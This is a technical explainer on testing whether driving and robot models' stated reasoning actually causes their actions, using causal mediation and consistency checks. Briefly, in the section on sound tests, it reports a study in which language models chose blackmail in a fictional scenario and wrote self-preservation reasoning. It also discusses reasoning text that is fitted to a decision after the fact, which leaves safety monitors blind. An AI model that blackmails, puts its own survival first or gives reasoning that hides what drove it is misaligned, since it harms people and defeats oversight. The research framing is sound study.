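# Testing Whether an Autonomous Agent's Stated Situation Picture Drives Its Actions

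## What a stated situation picture is and how agents produce one

Many autonomous agents describe their surroundings before they act. Some driving models write a sentence or two about the road ahead, some robots list the objects on a table, and some planning programs work from a chart of who is where. A *stated situation picture*, or stated picture for short, is any explicit description of this kind, whether the agent writes it or receives it from another component. Experiments can test whether the picture helps cause the action or only accompanies it. Most of the direct tests date from 2025 and 2026.

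In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) give the example of a driving model that writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" and then slows. They identify two separate claims in this example, that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing. Both must be true for the sentence to explain what the car did. If the model had written that the crosswalk was empty while facing the same street, the car should have slowed less or not at all. If there had been no pedestrian, the model should have neither written the sentence nor slowed.

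The slowing could easily have other explanations. The model may have learned to slow at every crosswalk, whether or not anyone is in it. It may predict more braking because its record of the car's recent motion shows that the car was already braking. Or the camera images may cause both the sentence and the slowing, without either affecting the other. A passenger reading the sentence on a screen could not tell these explanations apart.

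### Observation, picture and action

The *observation* is whatever the agent receives at a given moment: camera frames, usually its own recent speed and position, sometimes an instruction such as "turn left". The *action* is what it does next, which for a driving model means a planned path a few seconds long. The *policy* is the rule, in practice a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write a policy that reasons before it acts as a product of two parts:

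π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

Here o is the observation, z the written reasoning and a the action. The policy first produces z from o, then produces a from z and o together. Because the policy still has the images when it computes the action, the formula allows it to ignore z altogether. Any route from observation to action that does not pass through the stated picture is a *bypass path*. All the driving models described below have one.

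A stated picture written as prose before the action is called *reasoning text*, or chain of thought. It usually mixes a description of the scene with a decision. In their experiments, Manalu and colleagues edit sentences such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". The truck is part of the picture, while "nudge left" is close to a steering command. If changing "left" to "right" changes the agent's path, that shows the command affects the path, but not whether the description of the truck does. Foutter and colleagues divide the text into a scene description, a justification and a short command such as "yield" or "turn right".

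A stated picture can also be a data structure. The commonest kind is the *scene graph*, whose nodes are objects and whose labelled edges are relations between them. A small one for the street above could look like this:

```
pedestrian     -- entering -->       crosswalk
crosswalk      -- ahead of -->       own car
own car        -- travelling in -->  right lane
parked van     -- next to -->        crosswalk
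traffic light  -- facing -->         own car
```

Each line is one edge. A tester can delete the first line without changing the other four, which is much harder to do with a paragraph of prose.

### From camera image to path

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and language as input and outputs motor commands or a driving path, often after writing reasoning text. Most were developed from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a typical example, and the paper *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the steps in detail.

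A vision encoder divides each image into patches and converts them into tokens, lists of numbers in the same format that the model uses for pieces of words. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The tokens from the cameras, the car's recent motion and any written instruction then form one sequence. A language model, the "backbone" of the system, continues this sequence with reasoning text, computing each new token from everything before it. At every layer, the model stores two vectors for each position in the sequence, a key and a value. It compares later positions with the stored keys to determine how much of each stored value to use. This store, called the key-value cache, holds entries for both image patches and words.

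Alpamayo-R1 produces the path last. It computes 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, a tenth of a second apart, and converts them into points on the road. Using acceleration and curvature keeps the path within what a car can physically do.

A model learns how to write its reasoning text from training examples, but nobody has a record of what the human drivers in those examples were thinking. For the hand-labelled part of the Alpamayo-R1 data, annotators watched the two seconds before a manoeuvre and marked what might influence it. They then watched the next six seconds, identified the decision the driver had made, and wrote a short text linking the two. Large vision-language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the rest, with the car's actual trajectory among their inputs. In *AutoVLA*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave their labelling model the true driving action as a hint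 and collected about 52,800 explanations from two driving datasets.

Each training explanation thus justifies an action that its writer already knew. A model that imitates such examples learns which sentences go with which paths. It can do this equally well by letting the text steer the path or by deriving both from the images. *Alpamayo-R1* lists contradictions between reasoning and path among the weaknesses of this training stage, because learning the two jointly does not force them to agree.

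### How the text can reach the action

Stating reasoning before an action does not show that the reasoning influenced the action. Alpamayo is prompted to give its reasoning first and its trajectory second, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), an engineering study of the model's speed, assumes that the reasoning is "correctly reflected in the trajectory generation afterwards". The architecture guarantees only that the text can affect the trajectory. The kind of effect the text can have differs from model to model.

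AutoVLA has the most direct arrangement, in which one model writes its reasoning in ordinary words and then continues the same sequence with action tokens. Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, added 2,048 of these tokens to the vocabulary of a three-billion-parameter vision-language model. Each token represents a small shift in position and heading, and a lookup table converts the tokens into a path. Every action token depends on all the text before it, and also on the camera frames, the navigation instruction and the car's state. In AutoVLA's fast mode, a fixed phrase meaning that no reasoning is needed replaces the explanation, and the action tokens follow at once. The same network has therefore learned a working route from images to actions that bypasses any description of the scene, though this does not show that it ignores a description when there is one.

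In Alpamayo-R1, a separate network called the action expert performs the last step. It is a diffusion decoder that starts from random noise and refines it into a path, in ten steps by default. As it does so, it reads the backbone's key-value cache. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a study of how far engineers can shrink the model, specifies that each layer of the expert attends to the full cache of the corresponding backbone layer. The expert therefore has access to the images, the car's motion and the reasoning text together. Its training loss measures only how well the path matches the recorded drive and does not favor the reasoning text over the images.

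The backbone computes the cache entries for each word with the images already in the sequence, so those entries can carry visual information that the word itself does not express. The text does not affect the image entries, because the images come first. If a tester replaces the text and has the backbone process the replacement, the image entries stay the same, and the expert can still detect the pedestrian from them.

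Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, keeps this design and adds *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which the model produces its own outputs and receives scores for them. In the procedure that *Alpamayo-R1* describes, one of the scores rewards agreement between the text and the path. The R1 model that outside researchers have tested did not go through that stage, according to Manalu and colleagues, who treat the pair as differing only in this respect. That is a little too neat. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model card, names a newer backbone for version 1.5, and Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, also note a stronger backbone. When the two models behave differently, reinforcement learning is a likely reason but cannot be the only candidate. (NVIDIA has since renamed R1 "Alpamayo 1" and in August 2026 released the weights of a larger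 successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, built on the same plan.)

ORION, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the car maker Xiaomi EV, passes information from its language model to its driving planner through a single vector. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ORION* that the language model answers a series of questions about the scene, and the final exchange ends in a special planning token. Nguyen and colleagues count three rounds of questions, covering a general description, the important objects and the driving decision. A generative planner then turns the internal vector at the planning token into a path, without receiving the words or the images. The words can still affect the path, since the planning token comes after the answers and its vector draws on them, but the vector also draws on the scene features and on a memory of earlier frames. If an edit to the words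 leaves ORION's path unchanged, the model might never have used the words, or the edited detail might have been lost when the information was compressed into the vector.

### True, plausible, useful, faithful

People praise a stated picture for at least four qualities, and they often treat evidence of one as evidence of another. The picture is *true* if it matches the world, for example if there is a pedestrian where it reports one. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it a sensible reason for slowing. It is *useful* if producing it makes the agent drive better. It is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the action.

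Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness for language-processing systems, and the driving literature has adopted the distinction. If a pedestrian is at the crosswalk but the car slows because of the van in front, the model's statement about the pedestrian is true and plausible but unfaithful. A false statement can also be faithful, as when a model mistakes a letterbox for a pedestrian, writes that a pedestrian is crossing and brakes for that reason.

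Foutter and colleagues stress the distinction between useful reasoning text, which they call "functional", and faithful reasoning text. Much of the case for reasoning text in driving is that it is useful. For example, NVIDIA tested a small version of Alpamayo-R1 on a set of difficult scenes against the same model trained to output paths alone. Over six seconds, the best of six predicted paths lay on average 0.868 metres from the recorded drive with reasoning and 0.994 metres without. That is a real gain, but the two versions differ in their training as well as in what they write while driving. Learning to produce explanations may have trained the network to extract more information from the images, which could improve its driving regardless of what its sentences contain.

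For faithfulness Foutter and colleagues ask for something else. In their example a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model reasons that the neighbouring lane is clear and that a dashed line permits crossing into it. If those reasons determine the lane change, then with the tree gone the car should carry straight on. (A car that steered by the images alone might do so too, which is why changing the scene cannot settle the matter by itself.)

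Jacovi and Goldberg considered the yes-or-no definition of faithfulness unrealistically strict and called for a graded one. A graded definition suits driving models well because a path is a set of distances and speeds, and a sentence may shift it by ten centimetres or by ten metres.

The usual evaluations compare the text with reference answers and the path with a recorded drive, and do not measure any of this. Manalu and colleagues point out that a model can score well on both comparisons while its path follows some shortcut that the text never mentions.

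### Who relies on the picture

Developers already offer reasoning text as a safety feature. *Alpamayo-R1* lists run-time cross-checks and monitoring among its benefits, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a product summary, describes the resulting decisions as "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". A human or automatic monitor that checks the text for signs of trouble needs the text to be true and to drive the vehicle's actions. If the text reads "yielding to the pedestrian" but something else determines the path, the monitor will raise no alarm when it should.

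An engineer can waste effort on the wrong repair. Suppose the logs show that a car swerved and that the model had described a stopped truck where there was none. The engineer might add training examples until the model stops describing trucks that aren't there. If a bypass path caused the swerve, this training will correct the description without preventing the swerve.

Crash investigators are in a harder position, because they usually have one recording and cannot rerun the drive. A log that gives a reason for each manoeuvre may well describe the street accurately. Whether it is also evidence of what *caused* the manoeuvre depends on how that model's text and actions are connected, which experiments must have established beforehand.

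## What it takes, in causal terms, for the picture to drive the action

A crash investigator needs experiments that can distinguish between a few possible arrangements of the observation o, the stated picture z and the action a. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and d is a decision the network reaches internally before it writes anything.

```
picture as mediator          o → z → a
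parallel effects             z ← o → a
text fitted to a decision    o → d,  d → a,  d → z
mixture                      o → z → a  and  o → a
```

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. If the picture is the only mediator, the observation affects the action only through the picture. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of robot policies, describes "think-then-act" designs in these terms because they place language between what the robot sees and what it does. Intervening on the text in such a design strongly influenced the robot's decision. This result rules out purely parallel effects, but it is equally consistent with a mixture and a pure mediator.

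Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found signs in *Therefore I am. I Think* that language models choosing whether to call a software tool write reasoning to fit a decision they have already made. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, could sometimes detect the choice before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the other choice, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new one. Other models seem to decide later. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes could barely detect a policy's decision until the last quarter of its reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that an early probe reading may reflect the answer the model is about to mention rather than the one it will settle on.

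A tester who can only rewrite the text cannot distinguish parallel effects from text fitted to a decision, because rewriting the text leaves the action unchanged in both cases. Telling them apart requires changing d, inside the network.

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested which arrangement language models follow on mathematics and logic problems. They replaced the written steps with random ones while keeping the question. Separately, they kept the steps and added a misleading remark to the question ("I think the answer is", then a wrong answer). When GPT-4 multiplied numbers, random steps cut its accuracy from 82% to 4% and the remark did no harm, as one would expect if the steps mediate between question and answer. When it added numbers, random steps left accuracy at 99%, while the remark lowered it to 83%. GPT-4 evidently used its written steps for multiplication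 but ignored them for addition.

Fu, Bao and colleagues base their sorting on a significance test, which produces some odd labels. A five-point fall in GPT-4's accuracy on one logic benchmark counts as no effect of the steps, while a two-point fall in another model's addition accuracy counts as a real effect of the remark. They think that most models mix reasoning with explaining, so it is more useful to ask how much of the effect takes each route.

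### Observing a statement and setting it

Logs alone are a poor guide to that proportion. If a car rarely brakes after its model writes "clear", the reason may be that the crosswalk is usually empty at those times. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do-operator* distinguishes observing a picture from setting it. P(a | z) is the probability of an action among the runs in which the model wrote z. P(a | do(z)) is its probability when someone sets the picture to z from outside and leaves the rest of the system alone. In a causal diagram, do(z) erases the arrows into z and keeps the arrows out of it.

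When we ask whether the car would have braked if the model had not written "pedestrian", we should keep the pedestrian in the street and change only the sentence. Otherwise, we might reason that without the word there would have been no pedestrian, and so no braking. Philosophers have met the same problem in ordinary "if" sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains how David Lewis excluded such "backtracking" by holding the past fixed up to the supposed change.

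Sorting the logs by what was in the street does not remove all confounding, because image quality can affect both the text and the driving. In fog, for example, a network may miss a pedestrian, write "clear" and drive on. Among drives with a pedestrian present, "clear" would then correlate with not braking even if the car never used its text. Running the model many times on one fixed set of images removes this problem, because the text then varies only through random word sampling.

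### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines how much of an effect passes through a mediator. Let o₁ be a street with a pedestrian and o₀ the same street without one. Z(o) is the picture the agent writes on observing o. A(o, z) is 1 if the car brakes given observation o and picture z, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many runs.

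```
total effect             = E[A(o₁, Z(o₁))] − E[A(o₀, Z(o₀))]
natural direct effect    = E[A(o₁, Z(o₀))] − E[A(o₀, Z(o₀))]
natural indirect effect  = E[A(o₀, Z(o₁))] − E[A(o₀, Z(o₀))]
```

The total effect compares the car's actions on the two streets when the text is left unchanged. For the direct effect, the pedestrian appears but the car receives the text its model would write for an empty street. For the indirect effect, the street stays empty but the car receives the text its model would write for a street with a pedestrian. These effects are called "natural" because the text is always what the agent would write on one of the two streets. A *controlled* direct effect instead fixes the text at a value the tester chooses.

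These crossed conditions are a serious obstacle in medicine. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the drug's direct effect, a doctor would have to give each treated patient exactly as much aspirin as that patient would have taken without the drug. Finding that amount requires testing the same people twice, once with the drug and once without. With a neural network, the tester can do both runs, saving the text from the run with the empty street and supplying it in the run with the pedestrian.

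### A worked example

Suppose that a car brakes with these probabilities:

| | Model writes "pedestrian" | Model writes "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Crosswalk empty | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose also that the model writes the truth 95% of the time in either street. Each of the four combinations of street and text then gives an average probability of braking:

```
pedestrian present, its own text       0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.890
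crosswalk empty, its own text          0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.115
pedestrian present, text for empty     0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.710
crosswalk empty, text for pedestrian   0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.385
```

The total effect of the pedestrian is 0.890 − 0.115 = 0.775. The direct effect is 0.710 − 0.115 = 0.595. The remaining 0.890 − 0.710 = 0.18 is the effect through the statement, the braking the car would lose if the pedestrian stayed but the text were replaced with what the model writes for an empty crosswalk.

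Pearl's formula for the indirect effect starts from the empty crosswalk and gives a larger number, 0.385 − 0.115 = 0.27. In both calculations, the pedestrian raises the chance that the model writes "pedestrian" from 5% to 95%, a shift of 0.9. Changing the text from "clear" to "pedestrian" adds 0.3 to the probability of braking at an empty crosswalk, but only 0.2 with someone in the street, where the images already make braking more likely. Multiplying each by 0.9 gives 0.27 for the empty crosswalk and 0.18 with someone in the street.

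For the same reason, the direct effect of 0.595 and the indirect effect of 0.27 add up to 0.865, which is more than the total effect. Pearl proved that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change, here 0.595 − (−0.18). The direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear systems, where the influence of the text does not depend on the scene.

The terminology varies between papers. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls the version that gives 0.18 the "natural indirect effect". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had defined the same pair of quantities in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect and the "total" indirect effect. Two researchers could therefore give different figures for the share of this car's response that runs through its text, 23% and 35%, and both be right.

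Agreement between text and action is a much cruder measure. The two agree if the model writes "pedestrian" and the car brakes, or if it writes "clear" and the car drives on. This happens in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87% of runs with a pedestrian present and 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 87.5% of runs at the empty crosswalk. If the car braked just as often in each situation but its text had no effect on braking, agreement would still be about 85%. If the text alone determined braking, at the same rates, agreement would be about 93%.

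Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured direct and indirect effects in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Their intervention was a hint in the prompt, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and they studied reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They paired the reasoning written with the hint with the question without it, and vice versa. In all three small models, the professor's opinion worked partly through the reasoning on every set of questions. Whether the direct or indirect effect was stronger depended on the model and the questions. In a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of a hint placed in metadata was negative, meaning the reasoning lowered the probability of the hinted answer, so a single "percentage mediated" would make little sense there.

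### Foutter and colleagues' definition

Foutter and colleagues turn the pure mediator into a definition of faithfulness. For text in one piece, their condition comes to this:

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′), for every o and every z′

For the picture to drive the action, the observation must make no further difference to the action once someone has set the picture. Foutter and colleagues apply this condition to text in three stages (description, justification, command), where a change to any stage must carry through to all later stages. If a tester replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the images must have no way to restore the old course. The car in the worked example fails this condition because, with its text set to "clear", it brakes 70% of the time if a pedestrian is there and 10% if not.

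Such interventions are impractical to build into training, so the researchers also want a condition that a judge can check without altering anything. They later train a model to be that judge. The condition covers five pairs: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the command, the command and the path, and the justification and the path. A run counts as consistent only if the two items in every pair agree.

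Their proposition is that a faithful policy always passes this check if the judge is perfect. In a faithful policy, each stage comes from the one before it, so neighbouring pairs agree. The justification can affect the path only through the command, so the justification and the path agree too. No pair conflicts, so the run is consistent. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a car can compute its path directly from the images and still write text that matches in every respect.

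The second half of that conclusion is secure. The first half holds only if causal dependence and agreement in meaning go together, and they don't always. A car that turned left whenever its text read "turn right" would satisfy the causal condition but fail the check. So would the car that brakes for a letterbox it has described as a pedestrian, since its description does not match the scene. In a competently trained model, a contradiction between text and path is still good evidence, though not proof, that something other than the text produced the path.

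### Does a faithful picture have to carry everything?

Foutter and colleagues call their chain a "strong Markov assumption", meaning that each stage must summarise everything relevant that came before it. This is too strict a test for driving models, because no sentence of ordinary length could include everything that a planner takes from the images. For example, "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" does not give the distance to the crosswalk or the curve of the kerb, and a path depends on both.

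It seems fairer to ask only about the facts that the picture states. Divide the observation into s, the stated fact (whether a pedestrian is there), and r, everything else. The condition becomes:

p(a | do(z = z′), s, r) = p(a | z′, r)

The car may take the shape of the road from the images, but it must take the presence of the pedestrian from its text. A car that met even this weaker demand would drive at any pedestrian its text had missed. The 0.7 in the table is a failure of faithfulness, but the behavior it measures would usually save that person. An engineer could sensibly want both a strong effect of the text and a bypass path for emergencies, and would then need to know how strongly each affects the car's actions.

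Zaman and Srivastava defend incomplete text on different grounds. They argue that a network's computation is spread over many components, so a few sentences can only compress it. Under one common test, reasoning is unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer, and at least 80% of cases in their small models failed this test. But when they replaced the failing reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, in as many as 60% of cases in one setting, which suggests that the reasoning had influenced the answer despite omitting the hint. This defence is of limited use to a safety monitor, which may need to know the very cause that the text omits.

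### When the images have already settled the matter

Suppose a car brakes if the images show a pedestrian *or* its text names one. When both do, removing the pedestrian from only the images or only the text doesn't change the action. A tester who tried each change separately would conclude that neither the images nor the text matters, but the car drives on if the pedestrian is removed from both. At an empty crosswalk, adding a sentence that names a pedestrian makes the car brake every time. The measured effect through the text is therefore 0 at the occupied crosswalk and 1 at the empty one.

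Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that neural network experiments that alter one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes like these. Sometimes both causes operate together, as when two children's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. In other cases, known as *preemption*, one cause produces the effect and the other would have produced it if the first had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins. One shoots a dictator, and the other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. Her shot kills the dictator, but he would have died without it because the other assassin would have fired.

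A driving model could work the same way, relying on its text when it is present and falling back on the images when a tester deletes it. The deletion would then show that the car can manage without the text, but not that the text had no effect in the original run.

How often this happens is uncertain. Mueller reported that researchers had found preemption inside language models but had not yet found causes that were redundant at the same moment. He thought it more common for several causes to add up, each with a measurable effect. A driving path can show small effects that a yes-or-no decision would hide.

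His remedy is to inject a cause where it is absent as well as remove it where it is present. For a driving model, that means adding the word "pedestrian" at an empty crosswalk, and also choosing scenes in which the images permit more than one manoeuvre. This reasoning fits the robot-arm experiments in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), where corrupting the arm's text did the most damage in tasks whose goal was determined by language alone, so the camera could not make up for the loss. If an edit has no effect in a scene with only one sensible manoeuvre, that is weak evidence that the car ignores the text. The evidence is much stronger if the same edit also fails to change what the car does on an open road with two free lanes.

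### What behaviour alone leaves open

Without these interventions, we often cannot infer an agent's real picture of its situation from what it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, even under the generous assumptions that the agent acts on an internal causal model of the world, correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it learned, and always makes the best decision according to that model.

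One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two causal models that agree on everything an observer could record. In both, treatment 1 helps 60% of patients and treatment 0 helps 40%, with the same breakdown by blood pressure. The models make different predictions if every patient also takes a second drug that fixes blood pressure at a healthy level. Under the first model, treatment 1 would then help 80% of patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. Systems that had learned different models would therefore make opposite choices, but an observer couldn't tell from the records which model a system had learned.

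They also give the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. Suppose someone fixes a variable at the value z, the outcome Y is either good (1) or bad (0), and the observer has no other information about the case. The observer can then exclude decision d* in favour of d exactly when

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) > 1

where P_d is the distribution observed when the agent chose d. Both terms count only cases in which z occurred by itself, so the sum can exceed 1 only if z was already common. In the medical example the two possible sums are 0.6 and 0.2, and neither treatment can be excluded. If the observer knows only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, past behaviour excludes nothing at all.

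The same difficulty arises with a car whose recorded drives contain pedestrians only at crosswalks, because it may be slowing for the people or for the painted stripes. A log entry such as "slowing for the pedestrian" supports the first explanation, but the drives cannot confirm it. Bellot and colleagues show that evidence from several environments narrows the possibilities, as does knowing which variables share hidden causes. Their limits on what can be inferred apply to an observer who does not intervene on the agent itself, whereas a tester who rewrites its text or alters its activations has a different kind of evidence.

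### Requirements for a sound test

A test of the text has to change only the text. The images, the record of recent motion and the instruction stay the same, and the agent acts on the altered text without a chance to rewrite it. The tester should also edit descriptions and commands separately. Inserting text can itself disturb a model, so a *reinsertion control* feeds the agent's own unedited text back through the same procedure, which should leave the action unchanged. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning is a useful second control.

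An action can also change by chance. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) controlled for this by having the model always pick its most probable next word, so that only the edit could alter the result. A planner that starts from random noise needs the same noise in both runs. But each comparison then describes only a single run. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue instead for generating as many as a hundred continuations from the same point and comparing how often each outcome occurs. This takes far more computation, but it measures what the model tends to do.

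The replacement should also be something the agent might have written. Macar and colleagues studied language models in a fictional scenario where blackmail was an option and inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other runs had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. If an edit doesn't change the agent's action, the reason may therefore be only that the agent was unlikely to write the replacement text.

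In longer reasoning, a model can restore a deleted idea a few lines later, so the tester has to keep removing it. Macar and colleagues did this with statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The statements disappeared after a few attempts, but removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail, so they were not driving the decision even though they look like a motive.

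Showing that the scene changes the text and that the text changes the action does not by itself show that the scene changes the action through the text. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducked, though nobody would say the boulder caused his survival. In driving, a person waiting on the pavement might change the text from "road clear" to "pedestrian waiting, keep speed", and a tester might find that inserting "pedestrian crossing, stop" halts the car. Both effects are real, but the waiting person has not slowed the car through the text. To test the whole route, the tester has to insert the text that the agent actually writes for the other scene, as the formula for the indirect effect requires.

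Finally, the results should include the size of the edit's effect, in metres or in probability of braking, for both starting scenes, alongside the change that the scene itself produces. A twenty-centimetre shift in the path may be most of the car's normal response to the stated fact or a negligible part of it.

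## Checking whether the statement and the action agree

The simplest test of a stated picture doesn't require changing the agent. A tester sorts what the agent wrote and what it did next into the same few categories, then counts how often the categories match. This *consistency check* needs only ordinary logs, so a developer can run it on past drives. The sorting is difficult because someone must write rules for comparing a sentence with a planned path, and those rules can change the score considerably.

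### Sorting sentences and paths

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber give unusually full rules for this check. They use three categories of action: accelerate, maintain and decelerate. Three language models read each text and vote on which action it tells the car to take. On a sample of 200 texts, the vote matched a human's labels almost perfectly. The researchers classify the car's actual action by comparing its current speed with the speed its controller aims for next.

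Many driving phrases have no fixed meaning. "Maintain speed" at 8 metres per second means holding that speed, but a car that writes it while pulling away from a junction at 2 metres per second normally intends to speed up. The rules therefore let a text belong to more than one category, depending on the car's speed:

| What the text tells the car to do | Categories it counts as |
|---|---|
| Maintain speed or accelerate, at 5 m/s or more | maintain, accelerate |
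| Maintain speed or accelerate, below 5 m/s | accelerate |
| Slow down or stop, above 1 m/s | decelerate |
| Slow down or stop, at 1 m/s or less | decelerate, maintain |
| Keep distance, more than 2 seconds from reaching the vehicle ahead | same as "maintain speed" |
| Keep distance, 2 seconds or less | same as "slow down" |

Actions can belong to two categories as well. Above 1 m/s, a planned change in speed of more than 10% counts as accelerating or decelerating. A smaller change counts both as maintaining speed and as accelerating or decelerating, depending on its direction. Text and action agree if they share at least one category.

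Suppose a car is travelling at 3 m/s. If its controller sets a target speed of 3.1 m/s, the action matches "maintain speed" and contradicts "slow down". If the target is 2.9 m/s, the action matches "slow down" and contradicts "maintain speed", even though no passenger would notice the difference between the two speeds.

The researchers also divide the route into one-metre stretches and give each stretch equal weight in the average. A plain average over text-action pairs would mostly reflect waiting, because a car produces 100 pairs in ten seconds at a red light and only 20 in two seconds of cruising.

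### Agreement rates for ORION and Alpamayo

The tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one critical object per scene. The table shows the percentage of agreement when the car was more than 20 metres, 10 to 20 metres, and less than 10 metres from the object. A dash means too few observations.

| Scene | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 99 / 82 / 79 |
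| Pedestrian crossing | 91 / 59 / 40 | 94 / 56 / 47 | 100 / 94 / 92 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 87 / 64 / – | 96 / 13 / – | 100 / 92 / 90 |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 96 / 50 / 74 | 99 / 82 / 52 | 98 / 100 / 98 |
| Red light | 72 / 84 / 87 | 73 / 67 / 96 | 87 / 83 / 77 |
| Green light | 76 / 86 / 62 | 80 / 55 / 50 | 90 / 84 / 88 |
| Stop sign | 80 / 92 / 59 | 91 / 100 / 95 | 91 / 74 / 76 |

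Far from the object, all three models mostly cruise and state that they will maintain speed, so high agreement is easy to reach there. Closer in, ORION's agreement never falls below 74%, while Alpamayo-1.5's drops to 13% as it approaches a stopped car. But within ten metres of a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian in the lane, Alpamayo-1.5's statements match its actions more often than ORION's do.

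Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo's low scores to timing. The car brakes early and is soon crawling, while its text still calls for slowing down. Their rule doesn't count this as a mismatch at 1 m/s or less, so many of the mismatches probably arise at slightly higher speeds. Between 2 and 4 m/s, Alpamayo-1.5's action was classified as "maintain" in all but one of 2,125 stretches, and R1's in every stretch, whether the text called for accelerating or slowing. A stricter rule that compared only the main category would score both models at about zero in this range. ORION accelerated in 95% of the stretches where its text called for accelerating, and slowed in 81% of those where it called for slowing.

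Alpamayo's result is so uniform that the measurement itself may be responsible. The two model families use different controllers, and a controller that changes its target speed gradually will rarely cross a 10% threshold. CARLA also favours ORION, which was trained in that simulator, whereas Alpamayo was trained on data from real roads.

Even a fair agreement score would cover only the decision in the text, not the accompanying description. When a pedestrian stood in the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION's text mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time. Its stated action still matched its driving in 82% of stretches.

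### Left, right and the bend in the road

Steering seems easier to check than speed because left and right are opposites. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes where a model's text commits to going left or right and recorded which side of the car's starting line the planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ends on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" end points |
|---|---|---|
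| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |

They conclude that an Alpamayo model's stated direction gives almost no information about which way its path will go. That is correct on their measure, since 71 of 155 is no better than chance. But the measure has a weakness that affects Alpamayo much more than AutoVLA.

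Alpamayo often writes about nudges, which are small sideways shifts within a lane to clear an obstacle. A nudge is usually smaller than the sideways movement from following even a barely noticeable bend. At 10 m/s, Alpamayo's 6.4-second path is 64 metres long, and on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, following the road moves the end of that path about 4 metres sideways (the length squared, divided by twice the radius).

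*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a real example from the driving model Alpamayo-1.5. The model's text reads "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but its path ends 6.58 metres to the right because the lane bends right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moves from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the stated nudge. A check that used only the path's end point would wrongly record a contradiction.

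This error is common enough to matter. When Yu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge from raw coordinates whether the text and path agreed in 100 pairs, it wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 pairs that people had labelled consistent. It wrongly flagged 4 when it was also given the car's position relative to the lane.

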